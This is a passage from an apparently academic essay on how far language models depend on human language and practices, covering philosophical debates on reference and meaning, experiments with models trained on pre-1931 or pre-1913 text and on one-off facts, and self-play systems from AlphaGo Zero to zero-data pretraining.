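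Brandom's theory implies that correction in training doesn't by itself make a model a participant in a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* he imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a particular tree. The others may beat someone who breaks the rule or bar him from a festival. A beating might simply make him less likely to do it again. Barring him changes what he is entitled to do, which makes sense only among people who recognise entitlements. Training is more like the beating, because it changes what the model is likely to produce. Rewards changed what Brandom's parrot squawked in the same way, and he denies that the parrot makes claims.

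Correction in conversation is a better case. Suppose the client tells a chatbot that the deadline it gave is wrong. The chatbot withdraws the date, rewrites two later paragraphs that relied on it, and asks him where his date comes from. This looks a lot like keeping score of both parties' commitments. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* allows that a system that could maintain a coherent set of norms, explain itself by them and respond to corrections would have gone some way towards meaningful language use.

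Fenoglio would still deny that a trained system undertakes commitments. His criterion is "not behavioral but positional", so no behaviour could satisfy it. To undertake a commitment, an agent must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and punish it, and where it suffers if it loses their trust. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place.

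This makes participation depend on how people treat the system, which is close to what Brandom says about people. Suppose lawyers came to trust one translation system and stopped trusting another because of its record, and the systems kept a similar record of the lawyers. A follower of Brandom would have trouble saying what was missing without adding that a participant must also be able to suffer, which isn't part of Brandom's theory. Brandom is also wary of reducing norms to natural facts, but *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that what players of a language game experience as norms could look, from outside the game, like dispositions of the game as a whole. Seen that way, punishing a person and training a model differ less than they seem to from inside the game.

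Fenoglio's criterion also restricts what he can conclude. If no behaviour can count as taking part in a practice, then not taking part doesn't limit how a model can behave, and a model without any standing might still translate every letter perfectly. His argument is about who decides whether the translation is perfect.

### Borrowed words

Putnam couldn't recognise an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could recognise them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider whether a model's words might refer for a similar reason. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it, whereas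 the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

Now suppose Luke's only information about Peano comes from one short article that makes the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. He still refers to Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to Peano. So a speaker can refer to someone without any experience or accurate knowledge of him.

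If a model trains on the same article, it may produce the same false sentence. Sceptics say that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone can't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories, and that a history can fix what a name refers to even if nobody knows that history. Luke, after all, is wrong about the history of the name he uses. They conclude that the model's lack of eyes and hands doesn't matter, and that what matters is whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. They think its ordinary use of language counts in favour of membership, but they don't claim to have settled the question. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had also argued, in 2021, that the words of AI systems can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever wanted to revise the existing theories first, because they thought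 those theories were too centred on human beings.

A related dispute is over whether a language model's words are about our world. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi holds that the model builds a self-contained world out of the relations between words. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson draws on Davidson to question whether talk of a separate world makes sense. He argues that the model's words are about the world we share, even if it isn't clear that they represent it.

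The most serious objection to Mandelkern and Linzen concerns intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Kripke, who developed the theory of naming they rely on, required more than a chain of speakers. Each new speaker must also intend to use the name for whatever the previous one used it for. Kripke's own example is a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name traces back to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. If a model has no intentions, it can't intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, so its "Peano" may fail to refer to Peano, just as the ants' does.

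Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to one version of this objection. Reference can't require a speaker to intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. The remaining candidate is the much weaker intention to use a word as others use it. It is hard to decide whether a model has even that intention, because there is little agreement on what an intention in a model would be.

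Lederman and Mahowald avoid the problem by separating what a speaker refers to from what a mark on paper refers to. A photocopier intends nothing, but the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page still refers to Shakespeare derivatively, because a biographer wrote the word and meant him. Meaning is basic only when something with beliefs, desires and intentions produced the words. They call the view that language models are only cultural technologies "bibliotechnism". If it is true, everything meaningful that a model produces is derivatively meaningful, like the photocopy.

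But models also write new sentences, which have no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald address this with a series of simple programs. One picks single words at random from a corpus. Each word keeps its reference, as it would on a photocopy, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the string meaningless because the words came together by luck. Another program takes that same sentence and replaces the name with a different one from the corpus. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and meaningful, though false. The program took the sentence's structure from its input, and would have produced a different structure if given one. A modern model is sensitive to much more of the structure of its corpus, so a lot of its new text can have derivative meaning too.

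Newly invented names are harder to explain. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to make up a card game and name it. The chatbot writes a page of rules and calls the game "Tarvolo", a word we can assume is not in its training corpus. When she asks whether three people can play, it answers that Tarvolo needs four, which matches the rules. This answer seems to be true of that game. But no human had ever used "Tarvolo" for the game, or used the game's rules for anything, so the name cannot get its reference from earlier use.

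A bibliotechnist might say that the user gives the name its reference when she reads it, but the chatbot may have used the name ten times by then, and it would be strange if those uses began to refer to a game only once she read them. He might say instead that "Tarvolo" is short for "the game with these rules", and that those words have derivative meaning in the ordinary way. This is more promising, but he must then explain how the name became an abbreviation without anyone having meant it as one. Lederman and Mahowald argue that accommodating such names makes bibliotechnism more complicated, and less able to predict what models do, than the simple hypothesis that the system meant to name the game. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that view some credence should count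 invented names as some evidence that models have intentions, but someone who rejects it can accept the example without drawing that conclusion.

If they are right, the objection from Kripke is much weaker, because a system with intentions might well intend to use "Peano" as other people do. The card game is less of a problem for Birhane and McGann, who could accept that a chatbot can coin a word on request and still say that "unalive" needed a community with a reason to adopt it.

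### Written practices and ready-made concepts

Critics who say that models do not take part in human practices still have to explain why the models' outputs are so often appropriate. Wallis (2024), in *LLMs and the Human Condition*, suggests that most of what people write down describes practices, and that models learn the practices from these descriptions. He starts with a recorded conversation in which a child says he is hungry and his mother asks whether he has done his geography homework properly. She quizzes him on the capital of Brazil and then on Venezuela before she offers him some cereal. Most of what she says has nothing to do with food, but English speakers follow the conversation easily.

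Wallis thinks we understand the exchange between the mother and child by recognising two familiar practices, getting something to eat and checking homework, and knowing how each tends to go. The usual explanation is that we work out what each of them believes and wants. On Wallis's account, the child has to decide which practice to continue with, but he doesn't need a theory of his mother's mind to do so. Wallis argues that a model given "I'm hungry" likewise doesn't need to reason from cereal to food and from food to hunger. It can draw on many descriptions of parents feeding children and produce a version that suits the prompt.

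Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, connects this with Vygotsky, whose co-workers interviewed people without schooling in remote villages. An interviewer asked one man which of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet could share a name. When the interviewer suggested that three of them were tools, the man answered that people still needed the wood to build anything. He grouped the objects by the work they were used for. Wallis believes that completing text gives a model this "primitive" kind of thinking, and that a model would have to learn to think with symbols as children do, by interacting with people who already can. He applies the same idea to a chatbot's notorious advice to put glue on pizza. In his view, the model was engaged in the practice of convincing a reader rather than the practice of making a good pizza.

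Wallis uses chess as an example of how far completion can go. Some language models play a decent game when given the moves in standard notation, where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3. Wallis says that such a model may be completing the performance of a good game without any notion of pieces on a board. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who holds the opposite view that a system has to understand what a text is about to become really good at predicting the next word. Hinton's view has some force in chess, since good players soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, and keeping track of the board would then greatly help in choosing a legal move. Wallis answers with a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that has no map and no goal, and finds its way through a maze by recalling which sequence of behaviours led to "eating" last time. This shows that completion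 can replace planning in a small maze, but not that a language model plays chess in the same way. Researchers would have to examine the inside of the model to find that out.

Wallis's emphasis on descriptions may also be misplaced, because where people carry on a practice in writing, a model learns from the practice itself. A corpus contains thousands of real solicitors' letters as well as advice on how to write them, and writing such letters is a large part of a solicitor's work. Swimming is different, since text can only describe it, and someone who has only read about swimming can't swim.

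Lupyan and colleagues give language a larger role. They argue that a vocabulary is a store of concepts that earlier speakers worked out, and that learning these concepts is far easier than reinventing them. Their clearest example is words for exact quantities, which hardly anyone could invent but any child can learn to count with. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when everyone around them counts, as researchers found with home signers in Nicaragua. A language has thousands of such concepts. They argue that a network has to learn how people use these concepts to predict text well, and that it picks up a compressed model of the world as people see it in the process.

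This would explain why training on text leads to so many abilities that aren't about text. Lupyan and colleagues note that an untrained network lacks systematicity, the ability that lets someone who understands "Mary loves John" also understand "John loves Mary". Many philosophers and psychologists had thought that a learner needed this ability before it could learn a language. The models develop it through exposure to language.

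Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists object that language is a tool for communicating thoughts that people can have without it. The brain areas that respond when someone reads a sentence don't respond when she does arithmetic or works out what another person believes. Lupyan and colleagues reply that two abilities may be separate in an adult even if one helped to build the other. Adults who lose language after a stroke can usually still tell what others believe, whereas the Nicaraguan home signers did poorly on tests of this ability. Both findings fit the idea that language helps people acquire the ability but isn't needed to keep it, though the home signers' lack of schooling may also have contributed to their poor results.

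Even if the reply succeeds for people, it doesn't follow that a machine needs language. Text may have worked so well because there is so much of it, on so many subjects. Other data with enough structure might have worked equally well. Lupyan and colleagues offer their claim about machines only as a prediction.

### What each view implies about dependence

The cultural-technology thesis mainly supports dependence in origin. Farrell and Shalizi can point to the texts and people a model learned from, but that establishes only the weak claim. The thesis also gives some support to dependence in use, because Farrell and colleagues stress that people need skill and background knowledge to get anything useful from a prompt. Wallis also makes a weak claim about origin. Lupyan and colleagues come closest to the strong claim, but only for distinctively human abilities, such as reasoning by analogy.

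Fenoglio, Birhane and McGann, and Mandelkern and Linzen all argue for dependence in standard. They agree that what words mean depends on a community, but disagree about who belongs to it. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model may join by picking up words that already have a history, as Luke did from one article. Fenoglio thinks others would have to be able to hold the model to what it said. These conditions may be compatible, because referring to Peano may demand much less of a speaker than making a claim about him does. A model's "Peano" could then refer to Peano even if only its users were committed to anything about him.

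## Experiments that change the human text a model learns from

Researchers can find out which parts of a corpus an ability depends on by training two models on different text and comparing what they can do. Both models have the same architecture (how a network's parts fit together) and use the same amount of computing in training.

Comparing models trained on different texts shows the effect of one feature of the text only if the texts differ in that feature alone. This is hard to arrange with human writing, because two corpora that contain different facts usually also differ in their subjects, style and misprints.

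### A model that stops at 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. Talkie has 13 billion weights and a corpus of 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 because American copyright on works up to that date has expired. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. According to the team's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computing.

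On average, the twin did better on standard tests. Some of the questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models were close on language understanding and numeracy, but the one trained on older text was further behind on tests of knowledge.

This is what one would expect if knowledge and skill depend on text in different ways. The winner of the 1966 World Cup is a contingent fact, which nobody can work out from general structure, so a model can't learn it from 1920s newspapers, however many it is trained on. English grammar and simple arithmetic appear in text from both periods. The result suggests that a model can learn these skills without modern text, but not that it could learn them without human text, because both corpora contain many examples of people using them.

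### Python for a reader from 1930

Levine and colleagues also gave a programming test to several pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on modern text that includes program code. The test, HumanEval, consists of short problems in Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. The prompts included other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the others, though they improved slowly when trained with more computing power. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

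In Talkie's most interesting success, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write a function that decodes it. The encoder turns each letter into a number from 0 to 25, adds 5, takes the remainder after division by 26, and turns the result back into a letter. For example, "y" is 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, so "y" becomes "d". Talkie copied the line that does this calculation and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. To decode "d", the new line calculates 3 − 5 = −2, for which Python gives a remainder of 24, or "y".

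Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and the model changed the only one that needed changing to decode the message. But it had 100 attempts, so it could have found the answer by luck while making small changes to a copied line. Its corpus probably also described ciphers of this kind, which go back to Julius Caesar. In that case, the model applied something it had learned from old books to a notation it had only just seen.

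Talkie's few one-line programs show that a model can write some Python without training on it. But talkie still relied on programmers' help, because it needed human-made examples in the prompt to show it what a Python function looks like. The twin had already learned from such examples during training.

### Differences other than the date

Nobody published text digitally in 1930, so software had to read the corpus from scans. This introduced errors. On one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, Dorothy's name contained a bracket and a vertical bar. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues compared a model trained on machine-read text with one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. With the same amount of computing, the model trained on machine-read text reached only 30% of the other's performance. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to about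 70%. Some of talkie's disadvantage may therefore come from scanning errors. If so, its abilities depend less on modern text than they appear to.

Facts from later years can leak into a model's training text when a library records the wrong date for a modern book or an old book has a new introduction. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The version with 13 billion weights can also give a little information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

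A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also helped to train the chat version of talkie by scoring its answers during reinforcement learning. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of web lists. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) concludes that the chat model "isn't entirely pure". This does not affect the comparison with the twin, because that comparison uses talkie's base model, which never went through reinforcement learning.

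Differences in subject matter are harder to control for. In its code notes, talkie-lm warns that the old and modern corpora cover significantly different subjects. If the twin does better on a science question, its training text may have included more recent science or just more science. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used talkie in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) to study how people today judge the morals of the past. They say no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

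Other researchers could separate some of these differences if they had the corpus. Levine told Willison that the team will do its best to share it, or at least the scripts needed to rebuild it. The team also planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. Yakura and colleagues, writing later that year, still describe the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest of its kind.

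### Tests in period English

A historical model may also do badly because the tests are in modern English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, examined this with their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

They used HellaSwag, a test that gives the start of an everyday scene and four ways it might continue. First they removed questions that needed knowledge from after 1800. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25%.

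| Model | Training text | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | before 1931 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | modern | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Changing the style of the questions had a much larger effect than removing modern topics, which made little difference. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion weights, led talkie by 16 points on the original questions and by less than 2 on the rewritten ones. Much of its lead seems to have come from familiarity with modern prose rather than better knowledge of what happens when people cook or fish. The rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, but that alone would tend to move every model's score in the same direction. Instead, the modern models' scores fell and TypewriterLM's rose, though talkie's small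 gain could be chance.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models school science questions. On the harder set, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019, scored 28.2%. Most of these questions have four options, so neither model did much better than guessing, though the researchers take the result as a sign that TypewriterLM has some ability to reason. Talkie scored 35.6% and Qwen3-4B scored 51.6%.

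Luo and colleagues also measured leakage, by asking each model about events before and after its cutoff. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 0.9% of 1,025 later events, and never with the correct year. It gave correct information about only 53.3% of earlier events, so the test would miss some leaked facts. TypewriterLM had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to a periodical that started before 1913. The catalogue dated every volume by the year the series began, so the training text included later volumes.

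### Facts that appear only once

Researchers can change how often facts repeat in the corpus instead of removing a whole period from it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* to find out what helps a model propose true statements that are not in its training data.

Their theory starts from an estimation method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, including 20 whose species she saw only once. Good's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen. If so many species have turned up only once, there are probably many others that haven't turned up at all.

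Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models in 2024. If 20% of the statements in the training data appear exactly once, there is about a 20% chance that the next true statement from the same source will be new. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must therefore give a similar share of its probability to statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala considered facts such as the year a novel came out, where nothing distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones. Nearly all of the model's guesses among them will be false, so it must hallucinate at roughly this rate.

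Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific facts have more structure. What chemists already know makes some untested compounds much more plausible than others. They therefore divide unseen statements into a "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast remainder in which almost everything is false. The size of the bounds depends on four quantities:

- μ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.
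- α and β are the lowest and highest probabilities that a candidate on the frontier is true.
- ρ, the leakage, is the share of the model's probability for unseen statements that goes to the remainder instead of the frontier.

If *D* is the total probability that the model is expected to give to true but unseen statements, then, leaving out error terms,

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ *D* ≤ βμ.

With μ = 0.2, α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the model can assign at most about 0.2 of its probability to the frontier, and at most half of that falls on true statements, so the upper bound is 0.10. For the lower bound, half of the 0.2 leaks away and at least a fifth of the rest falls on true statements, which gives 0.02.

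Poor calibration or a small dataset widens this range at both ends. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence in each bound, sampling error alone widens the range to about 0.015 to 0.118. For these values of α and β, the model would also produce between one and four false candidates on the frontier for every true one.

The bounds do not guarantee that a model will discover more when more of its facts appear once. If μ falls to 0.1, the range becomes 0.01 to 0.05, which overlaps with the range for μ = 0.2. Experiments are needed to test whether discoveries increase.

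### Counting discoveries

For materials science, Uzunoglu and colleagues used the Materials Project, a public database. The training examples came from its November 2024 version, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. The model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties, and an outline of the crystal that didn't show which atom was where, and it had to give the exact formula. A fact counted as appearing once if no other training example used the same set of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, have the same set, hydrogen and oxygen.

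The researchers further trained two existing language models on datasets of equal size, in which the share of one-off element sets ranged from 0% to 100%. Both models made more discoveries as this share increased. With 16 attempts at each formula, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when no element set was a one-off, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range, and the rise in the lower half is small enough to be noise. Removing the crystal outline lowered the scores, but the gain stayed about the same size.

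A dataset with more one-off sets is usually also more varied, and variety could explain the result. To check, the researchers drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 element sets each time and changed only how many examples came from each set. Discoveries still increased as the share of examples from one-off sets rose from 0% to 40%, which rules out variety as the whole explanation. But raising that share also means repeating the remaining sets more often. At 0%, every set appears twice, whereas at 40%, 4,000 sets appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. These heavily repeated sets might have contributed to the gain.

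The second task was to find a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would alter its regulatory activity (its effect on how strongly genes are switched on) by given amounts in three types of cell. Here a sequence counted as a one-off if it shared at most 150 letters with any other in the training set. Again, both models made more discoveries when one-offs made up more of the training data.

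Training on the same materials data three or five times removed the effect. The model's calibration got worse as the share of one-offs rose, and discoveries stayed roughly flat, as the theory predicts. The benefit also depended on the subject. A model trained only on DNA got no better at finding materials when its DNA examples contained more one-offs, though adding DNA examples to materials examples helped somewhat.

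These results concern only the last part of training. Both models had already learned from a large amount of human text, and in the second stage they also learned from explanations that Claude Opus 5 had written after seeing the correct answers. "Discovery" here means matching an entry that was already in a database, and the model gets no credit for proposing a different material that would have met the same requirements.

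### Disguising a famous episode

Instead of changing the training text, researchers can disguise the question so that the model can't easily connect it with anything it has read. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of this kind on an open model with 20 billion weights. For each question, the model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. One question compared Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 theory, which kept the aether, an undetected medium that was supposed to carry light, with Albert Einstein's 1905 theory, which did without it.

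The model saw each episode with its real names, and again with every name replaced by an arbitrary label. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the names and in 48% without them, where chance would give 50%. A third version also left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and the model scored 53%. The paper concludes that, on these episodes, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations.

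Relativity was an exception because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) identifies the theory whatever the other terms are called, so the model got it right every time, even in disguise. With relativity excluded, the model was right in only 17 of the 48 disguised trials. On quasicrystals, whose atoms are ordered but never repeat in a regular pattern, its score fell from 100% to 50%, as one would expect if it had been relying on memory.

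The researchers made up two of the five episodes as controls, but names still raised the model's score on these from 25% to 83%. The model can't have read about invented episodes, so the names must have helped in some other way. Familiar scientific words may make a description easier to follow. The test also repeated the same five episodes twelve times each, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* makes no claim about any others.

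### Records and practices

All of these experiments change a record or make it harder to use. They are good evidence that particular abilities depend on the record's contents, but a record is not a social practice. The Materials Project lists formulas and calculated properties. Chemists needed practices to produce it, since they had to agree on a notation and decide which materials to include, but the model received only the entries. Training on an identical list produced by an unattended machine would have had the same effect.

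Talkie's corpus is more closely connected with practices. Its court judgments and patents, like solicitors' letters, are part of a practice and don't just describe one. Instruments that measure nature would not have recorded them. But talkie was trained on the finished documents and took no part in arguing cases or applying for patents. Replacing one body of human writing with another also can't show whether human writing was needed at all. Testing that would require a system trained without any human text.

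## Learning with no human examples

The best-known systems that learned without human examples play board games. They show how well a program can learn a human game without copying skilled players, though they aren't language models. In 2026, researchers took a similar approach with the type of network used in language models, training it only on data that another network had generated.

### From human games to self-play

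One of the networks in DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human games to predict experts' moves, then improved through self-play. In March 2016, a version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play instead.

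AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations 1,600 times. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. The first, *Q*, is the average estimate for the positions it has reached through that move. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried:

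bonus = *k* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries across all moves, and *k* is a constant. In a made-up example, *k* is 1 and *T* is 100. Move A has *Q* = 0.10, *P* = 0.5 and 80 tries, so its total is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Move B has *Q* = 0.05, *P* = 0.1 and 5 tries, so its total is 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22. The search tries B next, although A looks better so far.

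Training then moves the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the tries, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days, through 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some human-designed features.

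The 100–0 result alone doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back, because the older program also had a different network and search. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on amateur games from an online server. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But it played worse, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. A network trained on professional games might have done better, and Master surpassed the best human players after starting from human games.

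Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero found much of what people know about Go. It discovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later favoured variations that were new to professionals. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Its success shows that a system can become good at Go without learning from people who play it.

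In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general program that learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. MuZero, which followed in 2019, searched ahead using a learned model of the game, so programmers no longer had to build the rules into the search. They still had to run the game, tell the program which moves were legal in the current position, and report the result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned to play Atari video games.

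### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program that learns chess without human examples seems to develop some concepts that people already use and others that they can't follow. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines from its own search. A pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger (or consistently weaker) along the chosen line became a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if it passed two tests:

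- An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn it from examples and then apply it to new positions.
- The pattern had to fit AlphaZero's games better than a sample of grandmasters' games.

The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

In one position, White moves a bishop to attack, waits for Black to answer with a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it from the start. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. White would be losing without the pawn move, so the bishop's detour only looks like a wasted move.

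Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The sample was small, and no comparison group practised without the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

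If the result holds up, AlphaZero's self-play produced knowledge that human chess players lacked but could learn. The grandmasters could see why the moves were good because they played by the same rules as AlphaZero. One of them called an idea "not natural" but useful.

### Training on invented programs

Success at Go and chess says little about language models, which have to predict text on every subject. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether a network of the same type could learn anything useful for that task without seeing natural data of any kind. They used two small networks, a generator and a learner, both starting from random weights. Training repeats four steps:

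1. The generator writes short programs.
2. A universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation, runs each program. The output is a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner predicts each byte from the ones before it, and its weights change as they would in ordinary pretraining.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs whose output extends the learner's recent progress.

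One such program is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign adds 1 to an empty memory cell. The brackets form a loop that repeats as long as the cell isn't zero. Each time round, the full stop outputs the number in the cell and the two plus signs add 2 to it. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 255, after which the count wraps round to 1.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But random numbers are very hard to predict, and the learner can't learn anything from them. So they instead compared the changes that an output would make to the learner's weights with the changes that training had already made since its halfway point.

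Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner has only two weights, and that the first has risen by 3 since the halfway point and the second by 1. To predict a certain program's output better, they would have to rise by a further 2 and 1. Multiplying each weight's past change by the further change it needs, then adding the results, gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, a high reward. A program that outputs random numbers might require changes of −1 and 3, which gives −3 + 3 = 0. Output that the learner can already predict requires hardly any change, so the reward is also close to zero. The real calculation covers every weight, rescales each one and ignores the sign of the total.

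### Predicting text, pictures and music

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, photographs, speech, classical melodies, program code and DNA, all converted to bytes. They measured its error in bits per byte, on which treating all 256 values as equally likely scores 8. As they spent more computing on self-play, the error fell along a power law:

error = floor + *A* / (computing)^*b*

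For text, *b* was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the gap between the error and its floor. For photographs it was 0.145 in one encoding, and for melodies 0.249. The values for text, photographs and speech were somewhat higher than other researchers had found when training directly on such data, while those for code and formal mathematics were lower.

These values describe how fast the error approaches its floor, but the floor may be high. In a comparison using models with only a million weights, the error on web text was 5.34 bits per byte. A predictor that knew only how often each character occurs in English would have an error of about 4 to 5. The model had learned something relevant to text but was still far from being able to write it.

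The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt. Given enough of them, it almost always succeeded at reversing a string, looking up a value in a list of pairs, and keeping track of a stack (a pile from which the last item added is removed first). When adding two numbers, with totals wrapping round at 256, it first guessed common bytes, then tried copying numbers from the examples. After about four examples, it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and by eight examples it got the first four right as well.

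Meanwhile, the generator had begun to write programs whose output followed familiar mathematical sequences. By round 512, one of these programs produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Cowsik and colleagues also drew 164 million programs at random and found none that produced the Fibonacci sequence. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that random sampling at the same rate would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one.

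Random programs from the same language were also much worse training data, so the learner's gains came from the generator's choices and not just the language. A second comparison used random grammars, which are sets of rules for building longer strings out of shorter ones. Self-play worked better than the grammars on images, music and speech, but worse on text and code. The symbols in these grammars were arbitrary, but linguists came up with the idea of describing language by such rules. So on text and code, which people had produced, a human theory about structure was more useful than an open search for patterns.

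In another experiment, the self-play model then trained on natural data and learned faster than a model that started from random weights. On recordings of everyday sounds, it needed 320 million bytes instead of 496 million. The difference in error had shrunk considerably by the end of training, which suggests that a model can learn much of the same structure from natural data anyway.

### Universal structure and contingent information

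Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that a model learns from data. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world or community, such as who won an election or how English speakers spell "dog". Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying, or the nesting of one phrase inside another. They express a model's error as a sum of four terms:

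*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*Dc*^β + *C*/*Du*^γ

- *L* is the error, and *E* is the part of it that no model could remove, because the data are not fully predictable.
- *A*/*N*^α is the error from having too few weights, where *N* is their number.
- *B*/*Dc*^β is the error from having too little contingent information, where *Dc* is the amount available to the model.
- *C*/*Du*^γ is the error from having met too little universal structure, where *Du* is the amount.

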